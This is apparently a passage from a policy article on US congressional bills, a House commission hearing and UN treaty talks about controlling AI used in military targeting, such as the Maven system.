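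The House of Representatives wants to close this gap in the annual defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would make the Pentagon cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that in ordinary planning many people with different expertise check one another, while the reasoning of an AI system is almost impossible to follow.

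Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, agrees that the software needs oversight from Congress but worries about restrictions that outlast their purpose. Better software could make today's rule pointless, or even harmful if the rule kept staff from using a more accurate tool.

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill that two Democrats and a Republican introduced in July, would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, but only for the first five years. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that missile defence would be exempt. The check would help when software guesses wrong, as in the invented example of the villa mistaken for a command post. It might not have helped at Minab, because the false entry in the military database was itself a non-AI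 source. A better rule would require a recent source that doesn't depend on the one used to nominate the target.

Senators introduced six bills of their own in May and June. Most of them rely on a human being to catch the software's mistakes, Just Security finds, without specifying how much time or information that person needs. Some of the details would still help with nominations:

- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review.
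- Adam Schiff's would require tests in realistic conditions with civilians present, and a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks.
- Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions and write its civilian-harm office into law.

The Senate's version of the defence bill draws on several of these. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and calls for testing, training and a store of reports on failures. But it defines human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". That definition suits a drone better than Maven, which doesn't use force itself. An officer could have full power to halt an attack and still not know how a school got onto the target list.

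Just Security also notes that none of the proposals deals with the pace and scale of AI-enabled campaigns, and that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military deploys a system. Of the five remedies compared above, Congress has taken up parts of the record-keeping and the civilian-protection staff, while the other three (expiry dates, caps and sampling) would be new.

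On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but doesn't write laws, took evidence on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or Palantir, the two organisations that could have explained what Maven now checks. The main bills were already before Congress, and none seems to have come out of the hearing.

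A treaty on autonomous weapons might leave the same gap as the American directive. In November, governments meeting at the UN were deciding whether to start negotiating one. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the UN's working definition covers only a single system that both selects and strikes a target, so it would exclude Maven.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate still had only its Armed Services Committee's version. The two chambers normally agree on a compromise in December or January. If the House wording on target development survives, the Pentagon will have to write rules for software that nominates targets, but it will largely decide how strict they are.
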